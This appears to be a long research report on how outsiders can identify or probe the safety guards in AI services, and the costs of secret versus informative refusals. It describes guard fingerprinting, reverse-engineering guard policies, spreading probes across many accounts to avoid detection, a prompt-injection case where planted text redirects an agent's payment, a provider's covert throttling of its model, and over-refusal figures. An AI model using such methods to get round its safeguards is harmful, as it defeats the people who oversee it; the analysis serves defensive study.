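A score above 0.5 counts as a match. If the candidate blocks 45 of 50 inputs, a service that refuses 36 of them scores (36/45)² = 0.64, which is a match. A service that refuses 30 scores only 0.44. To match, a service has to refuse at least about 71 percent as many inputs as the candidate would.

The team tried to detect four open guards: WildGuard and the first three versions of Meta's LlamaGuard. They built 11 services around each of two main models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o. In each set, ten services had a different guard each and one had none. The test was right every time, for both input and output guards, and the choice of main model made little difference. It was also right for all 36 pairings of input and output guard, where each could be one of five guards or none.

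The scores for the original LlamaGuard show how far a match extends to related guards. These come from the services built on Llama 3.1.

| Guard in the service | Relation to LlamaGuard | Score as input guard | Score as output guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | The same guard | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AegisDefensive | Fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AegisPermissive | Fine-tuned from it | 0.81 | 0.96 |
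| LlamaGuard2 | Successor | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard3 | Later successor | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| WildGuard | Separate product | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Yang and colleagues wanted to find both a guard and any models fine-tuned from it (trained further on new examples), so they counted the two Aegis guards as correct matches.

The test was perfectly accurate on these services, but it needs the candidate guard's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it works only for guards that the observer can download. It does not cover filters that follow written rules, and Yang and colleagues describe identifying a fully proprietary guard as a harder problem that they leave to others. The guards in their experiments ran with default settings, while real customers often change the categories and thresholds. The team also built all the services itself, and no operator was watching for the test.

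The closest result to a false match was a score of 0.44, when the test for LlamaGuard2 as an output guard was run on a service that used LlamaGuard3. If there were more guards on the market, and more of them were related, some pairs would probably cross the threshold for a match.

A guard's owner could use the test legitimately, to find unlicensed copies. Yang and colleagues, who published the work in the findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, also call for guards that are inherently harder to identify. Operators have several possible ways to move toward this goal, but researchers have tested few of them for this purpose.

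### A private guard

Keeping a guard's weights secret defeats AP-Test, because the observer needs those weights to build the test. It also prevents attackers from practicing on their own copy. Aitel considered attackers' ability to do this the main weakness of secrecy for widely available software.

A private guard's decisions are still visible. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared how related models responded to difficult requests. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed systematically on biology, which the paper attributes mainly to a classifier that Anthropic runs with Opus. The comparison showed roughly which subject the classifier covered and that many of the refusals there were false alarms. But the researchers already knew about the classifier from published work, so this is weaker evidence that an outsider could have discovered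 it unaided.

*Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders can approximate a commercial system's guard policy from the system's outputs alone. Keeping the guard's weights private therefore protects its name and inner workings better than its policy.

Most operators can't easily build a guard from scratch. Yang and colleagues expect many of them to fine-tune an open one instead, which brings back the problem of descendants.

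### Deeper retraining

The two Aegis guards still matched the original LlamaGuard, which shows that fine-tuning may leave a guard's pattern almost intact. LlamaGuard2 and LlamaGuard3 no longer matched it, but Meta had changed a good deal between versions, including the underlying language model, the training data and the list of risks. Four guards are too few to show which of these changes matters or how much retraining is enough to hide the pattern. Nobody seems to have retrained a guard specifically to make it unrecognizable.

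Changing a guard's pattern of decisions may also make the guard less accurate. On the California legal texts, LlamaGuard's false alarm rate rose from zero in its first version to nearly 90 percent in its second. The first version may have had no false alarms only because it flagged very little. Still, an operator who retrains a guard to disguise it has to measure both false alarms and missed violations again, and would have to retrain and measure once more if outsiders learned to recognize the new version.

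### Several guards at once

An operator who runs several guards and blocks any request that at least one of them flags hides very little from a test like Yang and colleagues'. If one guard blocks an input, the combination blocks it too, so every verdict the test checks for is still there. An extra guard could interfere with the test only by blocking many of the same inputs.

The rule also adds up the guards' mistakes. Suppose three guards wrongly block 2, 3 and 5 percent of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless request gets through only if all three pass it, so the share blocked is

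1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.097, or 9.7 percent

Out of 1,000 harmless requests, the strictest guard alone would block 50 and the combination would block about 97. The combined total could be as low as 50 if the guards made their mistakes on the same requests, and would be 100 if their mistakes never overlapped.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. One was a guard in the usual sense, and the others included two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a filter for improbable text. The attack results below come from a search for disguised requests tailored to each defense.

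| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 83% |

The six extra safeguards made no measurable difference to security here, because the guard already stopped nearly everything, but they more than tripled refusals of harmless requests. A second kind of attack got past the guard 19 percent of the time, so it was less dependable than the table suggests.

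Testing the safeguards separately did not predict how often the combined system would refuse. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them individually, 60 percent of the harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 81 percent. The combined system refused 83 of the 100 requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt before the model answered it, and this caused the new refusals. Guards that only read text should not interact this way, so the overlap measured in separate tests should closely predict their combined mistakes.

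These rates are much higher than an ordinary service would see, because the harmless requests were counterparts of harmful ones. The full system also refused 99.5 percent of a second set of 400 harmless prompts, used to test for excessive refusal. The model without any safeguards refused 16 percent of that set.

A majority vote might hide a guard better. AP-Test relies on inputs that just one guard blocks, and these would get through if a request were blocked only when at least two of three guards flagged it. With the error rates in the worked example, only about 0.3 percent of harmless requests would be blocked if the guards' mistakes were independent. But a harmful request that only one guard flags would also get through. Published tests of combined guards do not seem to have measured whether voting hides which guards are in use.

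### A different guard each time

The operator could also keep several guards and pick one at random for each request. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of work on harmful content, describes a 2023 study that did this with whole language models and cut the success rate of attacks from 37.5 percent to zero. No one seems to have published a test of this with guards.

Choosing a guard at random for each input would probably hide less than it appears to. Suppose a service picks among four guards with equal probability, and an observer sends 50 inputs that only one of them blocks. The service refuses about a quarter of them, for a match score of roughly 0.06, so the standard test misses the guard. But a service without that guard would refuse almost none, and the chance that the random service also refuses none is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. An observer who knows that operators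 use such pools can therefore detect the guard by lowering the test's threshold, and can look for the other three in the same way.

Choosing a guard at random for each request makes an attacker's next attempt less certain. An attacker with one reliable attack for each of the four guards would need four tries on average, compared with (*k* + 1)/2 = 2.5 against a single unknown guard. But an attacker can also resend the same harmful request until it reaches the most lenient guard. If three of the four guards would block the request, it has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of getting through within ten tries. A service that always used one of those three strict guards would block it every time.

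Assigning a guard to each account instead of each request would stop an observer with a single account from finding all the guards. The hospital's nurse would also no longer have the same notes accepted in the morning and blocked in the afternoon. But two hospitals paying for the same service would then get different decisions, and an observer with several accounts could still find all the guards.

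### Limits on repeated queries

AP-Test used 50 inputs per candidate guard, so checking four candidates takes 200 requests for input guards and another 200 for output guards. If the service uses one of the candidates, it will refuse most of the inputs meant for that guard, so a limit on refused requests could stop the test before it finishes.

*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) proposes a limit of this kind. After a set number of consecutive blocks, the student has to wait or can send requests only slowly. The paper's benchmark consisted of single requests, so it never triggered the limit. A count of consecutive blocks would miss anyone who sent ordinary requests between the blocked ones. It might also restrict a nurse who reached the limit through legitimate work with crisis notes all day.

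A more basic weakness of per-account limits is that one person can use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by competing AI companies to train their own models on Claude's answers. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time. Someone with even a few dozen accounts could spread 200 requests across them and stay under any reasonable limit. Limits are therefore more useful against casual observers, or where opening an account requires a verified identity or a payment.

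### Detecting the probing

An operator can also look for suspicious patterns across many requests. The closest evidence comes from work on detecting attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers or to extract its operator's hidden instructions. None of the detectors below has been tried on attempts to identify a guard.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of recent requests with harmless requests from the past. Their detector converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then calculates

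difference = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the old batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both batches contain the same mix of requests, the difference is close to zero. The detector raises an alarm when the difference is larger than in 95 percent of comparisons between two harmless batches, so it needs no examples of attacks.

With batches of 1,500 requests, the detector raised false alarms 0.3 percent of the time. It caught every batch in which at least a quarter of the requests came from an attacker, 93.7 percent of batches in which a tenth did, and 59 percent of batches in which a twentieth did. In a test on part of the data, reducing the batch size from 1,500 requests to 100 lowered the detection rate from 74.4 percent to 1.2 percent when a twentieth of the requests came from an attacker.

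A 50-input test for one guard would make up 3.3 percent of a 1,500-request batch, which is less than the smallest share in the study. A search for four guards would make up 13 percent if it all arrived in one batch, but an observer could easily avoid that by spreading the inputs over several batches. The old requests also have to be free of attack requests. When 5 percent of them were attacks, the false-alarm rate rose to 62.7 percent.

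Detection also depends on what the requests look like. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, found that this detector and an older one recognized an attack that generated questions from templates, but neither could reliably tell normal traffic apart from questions taken from existing collections.

Watching each session separately keeps other users' requests from diluting the attacker's. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) link each request to the most similar earlier one in the session and train a classifier to recognize the resulting chains. In mixed traffic, their method caught 91 to 100 percent of attempts to extract hidden instructions, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.4 percent, and took about 33 milliseconds per request. It assumes that the attacker stays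 in one session and does not cooperate with other accounts.

Even a 3.4 percent false-alarm rate can be high when attacks are rare. If there were one attack for every 1,000 harmless cases, the operator would get 34 false alarms for each real one. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but it is hardly acceptable if an alarm leads to the account being closed.

Anthropic detected coordinated activity across accounts by using the prompts along with metadata such as shared payment methods and synchronized timing. But the smallest of the three campaigns involved more than 150,000 exchanges, about 750 times as many as a 200-request search for four guards. Detection is therefore more promising against observers who need a lot of data, such as those trying to copy a guard's whole policy, than against someone who only wants to identify the guard.

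### One form of input for every layer

Some differences between guards come from how they read a text rather than how they judge it. A guard that can't decode disguised text may pass a request that another decodes and blocks. *TRACE* found that encoded prompts made harmful intent harder for guards to detect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a text guard blocked nothing when the harmful request was inside an image and the guard received only placeholder text, so all the refusals came from the main model.

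A gateway could normalize requests, as Handley and colleagues' device normalized packets, by decoding disguised text, extracting words from images, and giving every layer the same plain version of the request. This could greatly improve security, since Zhang and colleagues' guard blocked more than three times as many requests when it received them undisguised. However, a real gateway would have to recover the original text itself.

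These results show what guards miss, but they don't show whether normalization makes guards harder to tell apart. Normalization should remove differences that come from decoding, but two guards with different policies will still make different decisions about the same plain sentence.

Normalization can also damage legitimate requests. If a programmer asks why a piece of encoded text is faulty, decoding it for the main model may remove the fault. The gateway could send the original to the model and only the decoded version to the guard, but then the two layers would again receive different texts. If the guard checks both versions and blocks the request when either looks harmful, a harmless request has two chances of being blocked instead of one.

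## What does an uninformative refusal cost users?

Most of the people who read a guard's refusals are probably not attackers. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1 percent are malicious. Its guard blocks 90 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest:

- malicious requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- innocent requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.005 = 4,995

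The guard classifies about 99.5 percent of all requests correctly, yet about 85 percent of the requests it blocks (4,995 out of 5,895) are innocent. This share depends heavily on how common attacks are, and would fall to about 35 percent if 1 percent of requests were malicious. One attacker may read hundreds of refusals in an afternoon, so innocent users probably make up a larger share of the people who see refusals than innocent requests do of the requests blocked.

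A gateway that makes every refusal look alike may force an attacker to probe more, but it also withholds information that everyone else could have used to finish their work.

### What a fixed message takes away

People who know why a guard blocked their request can often rephrase it. The hospital's nurse might only have to leave out one sentence of the crisis notes, but a stock apology does not indicate which one. The cause may even be text that the nurse never typed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company's classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory.

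Users also need details to appeal a refusal. OpenAI asks customers who report a mistaken block to include the exact safety message, the model, the time and, if available, the request ID. If every refusal has the same wording, the message won't help support staff, though they could still find the case from a reference number.

Software also needs the reason for a refusal, because retrying on another model does not always help. According to Anthropic, a "reasoning_extraction" block often comes from wording in the developer's own instructions or tool descriptions, and the remedy is to change that wording. Anthropic charges for these blocks, so if the category were hidden, developers might keep paying for retries that were bound to fail.

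Common measures of guard performance miss these costs. Kumar and colleagues define usability loss as the rate of wrongly blocked requests together with the delay a guard adds. Two guards that match on both would score the same, even if only one told users what to do next.

### How people react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. Someone asking for classic jokes, for example, might want to collect them for a coffee-table book or turn them into insults. Participants acted out both kinds of motive and saw five kinds of reply: a bare refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of help with a safer topic, general information without usable detail, and a full answer.

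Across 3,840 ratings, users rated bare refusals lowest. Refusals that gave a reason or offered other help did somewhat better. Responses that gave general information did best of the four approaches, with less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal on ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction. The user's motive made almost no difference to the ratings. People playing attackers also preferred full answers, so satisfaction is a poor guide to what a guard should allow.

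Zheng and colleagues defined general information as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and doesn't disclose that the model is refusing. Someone who relied on one might not notice that anything was missing, a drawback that such ratings may not capture. A guard that only returns a verdict can't write this kind of reply, so the main model would have to see the request to write one.

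The study covered single exchanges, and the researchers could not check whether participants stayed in role. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people 18 responses each, of which none, two or four were refusals, depending on the group. The rest were correct or false answers. The refusals were for lack of knowledge, not safety, and half of the groups that saw them also got a brief reason, such as conflicting information.

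| Refusals among 18 answers | Satisfaction without a reason (1 to 5) | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| Four | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The improvement in the second row was small enough that it could be due to chance. If safety blocks work the same way, a brief reason would help people who are rarely blocked more than it would help a nurse who is blocked every day. However, the reasons in this study did not suggest anything the user could do, and a message that did might remain more useful after repeated blocks.

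Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals also didn't make a system's other answers seem more accurate, so an operator can't count on users to see a refusal as a sign of care.

Other work suggests that fixed wording makes refusals worse for users. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 classification of refusals, cites earlier research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word, users either escalated or gave up. An operator reading the logs may also mistake a user who keeps rewording a blocked request for someone probing the guard.

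### When stopping is not safe

A refusal can do more direct harm when the model is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent steering a car toward an obstacle. If a guard blocks a bad steering command and does nothing else, the car still crashes.

Their guard replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. To decide when to step in, it estimates

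*V* = max over possible courses of action of (min over future moments of the distance to failure)

In the driving example, the distance to failure is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. *V* is the closest the car will come to failure if the agent does everything it can to avoid failing. If *V* is negative, the agent can no longer avoid a crash, so the guard has to act while *V* is still positive.

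In simulated driving, Pandya and colleagues compared this guard, which corrected the agent's actions, with one that could only stop the agent. The stop-only guard had the fewest crashes, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a guard. Adding a separate recovery method to the stop-only guard helped little, because that guard evaluated only the next action and often detected danger too late. The car reached its goal most often with the correcting guard. In a smaller shopping test, the correcting guard kept the cart within a $50 budget from seven of eight starting positions, the same as GPT-4o.

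The method needs a simulator that can show which actions lead to failure, and many tasks have none. The experiments also did not include an attacker who could learn from the guard's corrections.

### Explanations that attackers can read

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studied that problem with agents that use tools such as bank accounts and calendars. A guard checks each action and reply before it takes effect. If the guard rejects one, it writes a message to the agent's working record, which the attacker can read. The attacker can also alter the user's messages to the agent and the results that tools return, but the guard has a protected copy of the user's original request.

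One main measure was attack success, the share of harmful goals that the attacker achieves, such as a payment to the wrong account. The other was utility under attack, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes while the attacker is active. A program checked the state of the simulated accounts and calendars, so an agent's claim to have finished did not count.

The table shows results for 474 scenarios, with Alibaba's Qwen models as both agent and guard. Each scenario had five attempts and counted as a success if at least one succeeded.

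| Guard's message | Attack success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Fixed | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, untrained | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, after training | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Explanations from a guard that hadn't been trained to write them let through about 43 more harmful goals than the fixed message did, and saved only about seven more legitimate tasks. This happened even though the guard had written rules against revealing how it detected attacks. An operator who asks a guard to explain its refusals without training it to do so may therefore help attackers more than users.

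After training, the number of scenarios where attacks succeeded was within four of the number with the fixed message, and the agent completed about 46 more legitimate tasks. It still completed fewer of users' tasks than it did with no guard.

The training revised the guard's written instructions and left its model unchanged. Man and colleagues wrote 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate and a harmful goal in the same setting, so the guard could not just learn to distrust one kind of action. The attacker made five attempts in a row at each harmful goal and read every message. A language model then reviewed which messages had helped the attacker and which had helped the agent, and revised the guard's instructions. The attacker's instructions improved in the same way.

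Training only against the newest attacker could have left guards vulnerable to older attacks again, so Man and colleagues kept earlier versions of both sides. They chose the mix of past attackers that would do best against whichever mix of guards resisted it most. For example, suppose attacker A succeeds 60 percent of the time against guard 1 and 20 percent against guard 2, while attacker B does the reverse. An equal mix succeeds 40 percent of the time against either guard, so no guard can do well by preparing for only one attacker.

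Letting the attacker read the messages during training seems to have been essential. When Man and colleagues replaced the messages it saw with a fixed string, attack success in the final test was 39.5 percent, about the same as with untrained explanations.

Training also changed which actions the guard blocked, so the table does not isolate the effect of the message. Man and colleagues isolated it in another experiment, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the guard, by keeping the trained instructions for decisions and changing only the message. Utility under attack was 60.1 percent with a fixed message and 86.1 percent with trained ones. Attack success was nearly the same, at 22.6 percent with the fixed message and 22.1 percent with trained ones. With trained messages, the agent also needed about a quarter fewer tool calls per completed task. This is the best evidence so far that a guard can be informative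 without becoming weaker, though it comes from one kind of agent task.

### What a good message leaves out

Man and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rent payment. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The notice raises the rent from €1,100 to €1,200, but an attacker has added an instruction to pay a different account. The agent proposes paying €1,200 to that account, and the guard rejects the payment.

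| Message | What it conveys | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The request cannot go ahead as it is | The agent gives up on the rent increase |
| Too revealing | A recipient must appear in at least two transaction records | The attacker forges a second record |
| Trained | The user asked to change the amount, not the recipient | The agent corrects the payment |

The second message reveals a rule that the attacker can satisfy with a false claim. The third message refers to the user's own request, which the attacker can't change. This message explains what is wrong with the payment without revealing how the guard detected the problem.

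Man and colleagues tested a version of this illustrative example. The agent completed the rent increase in none of five attempts with a fixed message, but in four with trained messages. In one of those four, false payment details led the agent to try to change a Spotify subscription instead of the rent. The guard rejected the change and identified the correct payment, and the agent then updated only the amount.

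Messages that are harmless individually can become revealing when an attacker collects many of them. A guard with a secret list of approved recipients can safely tell a user that one recipient is not on it, but an attacker who gets an answer about every other recipient can reconstruct the list. The trained instructions therefore prohibit the guard from confirming or denying other recipients.

Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so another run might give somewhat different results. Their test attacker adapted during each attempt, but someone who prepared attacks against a copy of the finished guard might do better. They also did not test whether the messages would help an outsider identify the guard. Varied messages avoid the repeated sentence that identifies many guards, but they may still have a recognizable style.

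The need for a protected copy of the request is a larger limitation, because many services do not have one. The copy also helps only when the user is honest and someone else is interfering. When the hospital's filter blocks the nurse's notes, the request itself looks suspicious, so the guard has no trusted instruction to refer to. Man and colleagues did test attackers who made the requests themselves, and training still lowered attack success. But every request in that test was harmful, so the test could not measure what honest users would lose.

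### Switching models without saying so

An operator can avoid visible refusals by sending a flagged request to another model. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing this in ChatGPT for messages on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

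Many users had not known to ask about the switch to another model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI first presented switching as a safeguard for "acute distress" and then extended it to a wider range of conversations. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* reported that paying subscribers were angry at losing the model they had chosen. OpenAI later added the note "Used GPT-5" to some of the switched replies, as a user quotes in the forum thread *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025).

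For someone in distress, an answer from a more careful model may well be better than a stock refusal. But a person who gets a refusal at least knows they didn't get an answer. If the system silently switches models instead, the nurse might take a poor summary for the best the chosen model could do.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in February 2026 over Codex, its coding agent. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, users complained that false alarms about cybersecurity were locking them out of the newest model, and one quoted OpenAI's plan to notify people when their model was switched. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a notice that users saw by late April when Codex sent a flagged request to the weaker GPT-5.2. For the later GPT-5.6, OpenAI lets users choose whether to wait for an extra safety check or retry on a weaker model, and promises that this control will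 not switch models silently.

Anthropic went further in concealment when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It stated in the model's documentation that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests to help develop advanced language models, without notifying the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and replaced the hidden limits with a visible switch to another model.

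Anthropic's explanation, which appears in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), is a serious argument for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. This fits Swire's view that secrecy works best against a first attack. But the documentation had already disclosed that the limits existed, so developers in this field had reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including the many that the limits had not affected.

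Anthropic's later models show a notice and label each reply with the model that wrote it. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses and they can edit the message. If they leave it on, the conversation stays with the weaker model until they switch back, so one false alarm can affect many answers.

### Fuller explanations for verified customers

An operator could send everyone a short message and give detailed explanations only to customers whose identity it has verified. In the earlier example, suppose verified customers sent 40 percent of the innocent requests that the guard blocked, but only 2 percent of the malicious ones. Detailed explanations would go to 1,998 innocent requests and 18 malicious ones. More than 99 percent of the explanations would help legitimate users, compared with 85 percent if everyone received them. The other 2,997 innocent requests would still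 get only the short message.

Existing programs for verified users mostly reduce the number of blocked requests, and do not necessarily explain the blocks that remain. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives approved security professionals access to more capable or permissive models, and Anthropic has similar programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fuller explanations would be a smaller concession, since the guard would still refuse the same requests, so an operator might reasonably offer them to more people.

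Verification tends to favor established organizations. Anthropic's life sciences program is for organizations, and OpenAI's biology program is for researchers at approved ones. A student or an independent researcher could be just as honest and still get only the stock message. OpenAI also does not let organizations with managed workspaces pass their trusted access on to customers or other third parties, so a hospital could not rely on its software supplier's approval.

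A service also has to identify the person who sent a request. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that a whole organization can lose access because of suspicious traffic if it does not give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned. OpenAI could also use the identifiers to send a detailed explanation to one trusted employee without showing it to everyone who uses the organization's application.

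Verification does not stop a customer from sharing an explanation, and an attacker may take over or rent a verified account. It also fails in the situation Man and colleagues studied, where an honest user owns the account but an attacker can read the agent's working record. An operator could send the details to a separate page that only the account holder can open, and give the agent a message written on the assumption that attackers will see it. The user could then investigate or appeal, but the agent could not use the details to recover by itself.

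## What does secrecy cost testers, regulators and the public?

Independent testers may collect hundreds of refusals, but if all refusals look alike, testers cannot tell which part of the system produced them. A high count might mean that the guard works well, or that the guard does nothing and the main model is cautious. In the second case, the service could become much less safe if the operator switched models.

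### Crediting refusals to the right layer

Zhang and colleagues measured how misleading such a count can be. They calculated the guard's share of all refusals:

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

In one test, WildGuard blocked 28 of 100 disguised harmful requests and the model refused another 34, so the guard accounted for 45 percent of the 62 requests stopped. That share was very different in two other settings with the same guard, models and underlying requests.

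| What the guard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All of them | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The request without its disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A results table would describe all three settings identically, as WildGuard in front of a certain model. The total number of refusals rose from at most 74 in the second setting to about 99 in the third because the testers had shown the guard text that no guard in real use could have seen, but a reader would probably credit the rise to a better guard. WildGuard lowered the success rate of attacks by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker had sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the undisguised request.

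This mistake is easy to make. The original code for one defense that Zhang and colleagues tested has a single field for the prompt, so it cannot store the attacker's text separately from the plain request in the benchmark. Any faithful copy of the code has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues looked for similar hazards in four other test programs and a popular benchmark. They found some, but apart from the gap in their own measurements, they found no published figure that the mistake had inflated.

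Total refusal counts can also make very different guards look similar. In another test with requests in images, a system refused 100 of 100 requests with a guard that could read images and 91 with a guard that could not. The first guard produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the second produced none of the 91. The difference was obvious with a less cautious model, where attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time with the image-reading guard and about 60 percent with either of two text-only guards, the same as with no guard.

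The text-only guards also blocked none of 200 harmless requests in images, because they never received those requests. A tester who saw only that result might conclude that the guards were accurate.

The guard's share does not measure how much harm the guard prevents, since the model might have refused some of the same requests without it. To measure that, a tester has to repeat the test with the guard turned off, which only the operator can allow. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, because the main comparison covered two open models and two kinds of disguise, but the pattern held in 20 further combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested after writing down their predictions.

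Hidden filters also hinder research on other defenses. Zhang and colleagues tried one defense on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the provider's own content filter already kept attack success on text close to zero, leaving the defense little to improve. For the comparison in the table, they used open models they ran themselves, where they could be sure no provider's filter had interfered.

Anyone who runs the guard can calculate its share of the total from stored responses, but published results usually give only the total. An outsider needs something like Hackett and Garraghan's 40 prompts to estimate that share, and uniform refusals would remove many of the signals their method uses.

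### A dispute over election answers

Testers may also disagree with a company about which safeguards were running. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, summarized a study of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the study. The researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races.

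In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. One in three of Claude's answers to these questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). The nonprofit answered that it had found comparable results on the web interface.

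Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In 2024, Proof News reported that both Anthropic and Meta had said their APIs did not include their chatbots' election safeguards. These safeguards can include web search as well as guards. In its own tests, Anthropic found that two 2026 models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of questions about midterm candidates. A model tested through an interface with search turned off would have to rely on its training, so its answers would more often be out of date.

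But if the nonprofit is right about the web interface, missing safeguards do not explain much of Claude's error rate. A record of which interface and safeguards handled each answer would probably settle the matter. Without one, voters cannot check either the serious accusation or the reasonable reply to it.

The same study groups refusals with other failures to answer. For Spanish-language questions about voting, 32 percent of responses were "a refusal, an error or no answer", compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. The combined figure doesn't show whether the cause was a guard that is too sensitive to Spanish, a model that declines more often in Spanish, or a failed connection, and each would need a different repair.

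### What the law requires companies to disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish a general safety framework and a report on each new model. The framework covers how they assess dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. The report includes summaries of the model's risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third parties took part.

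Other information goes only to the state. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's public records law does not cover these reports.

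In the published documents, a developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A developer could use this rule to withhold a guard's name or threshold, but it would have to disclose the omission. The law also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. According to the California Governor's Office (2025), the state's attorney general can enforce the law through a civil penalty.

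But SB 53 would do little for the hospital. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A filter that wrongly blocks crisis notes falls far below that threshold, and the company that sells the drafting tool has probably not trained a frontier model. The law also doesn't require developers to separate guard blocks from model refusals.

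By late 2026, two more states had similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the acts in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California has also begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026, its governor signed SB 813. According to CIO Dive, the law sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

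The European Union relies partly on a voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models who sign the code's safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries when this is necessary to assess or reduce the most serious risks, and may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or disclose sensitive business information.

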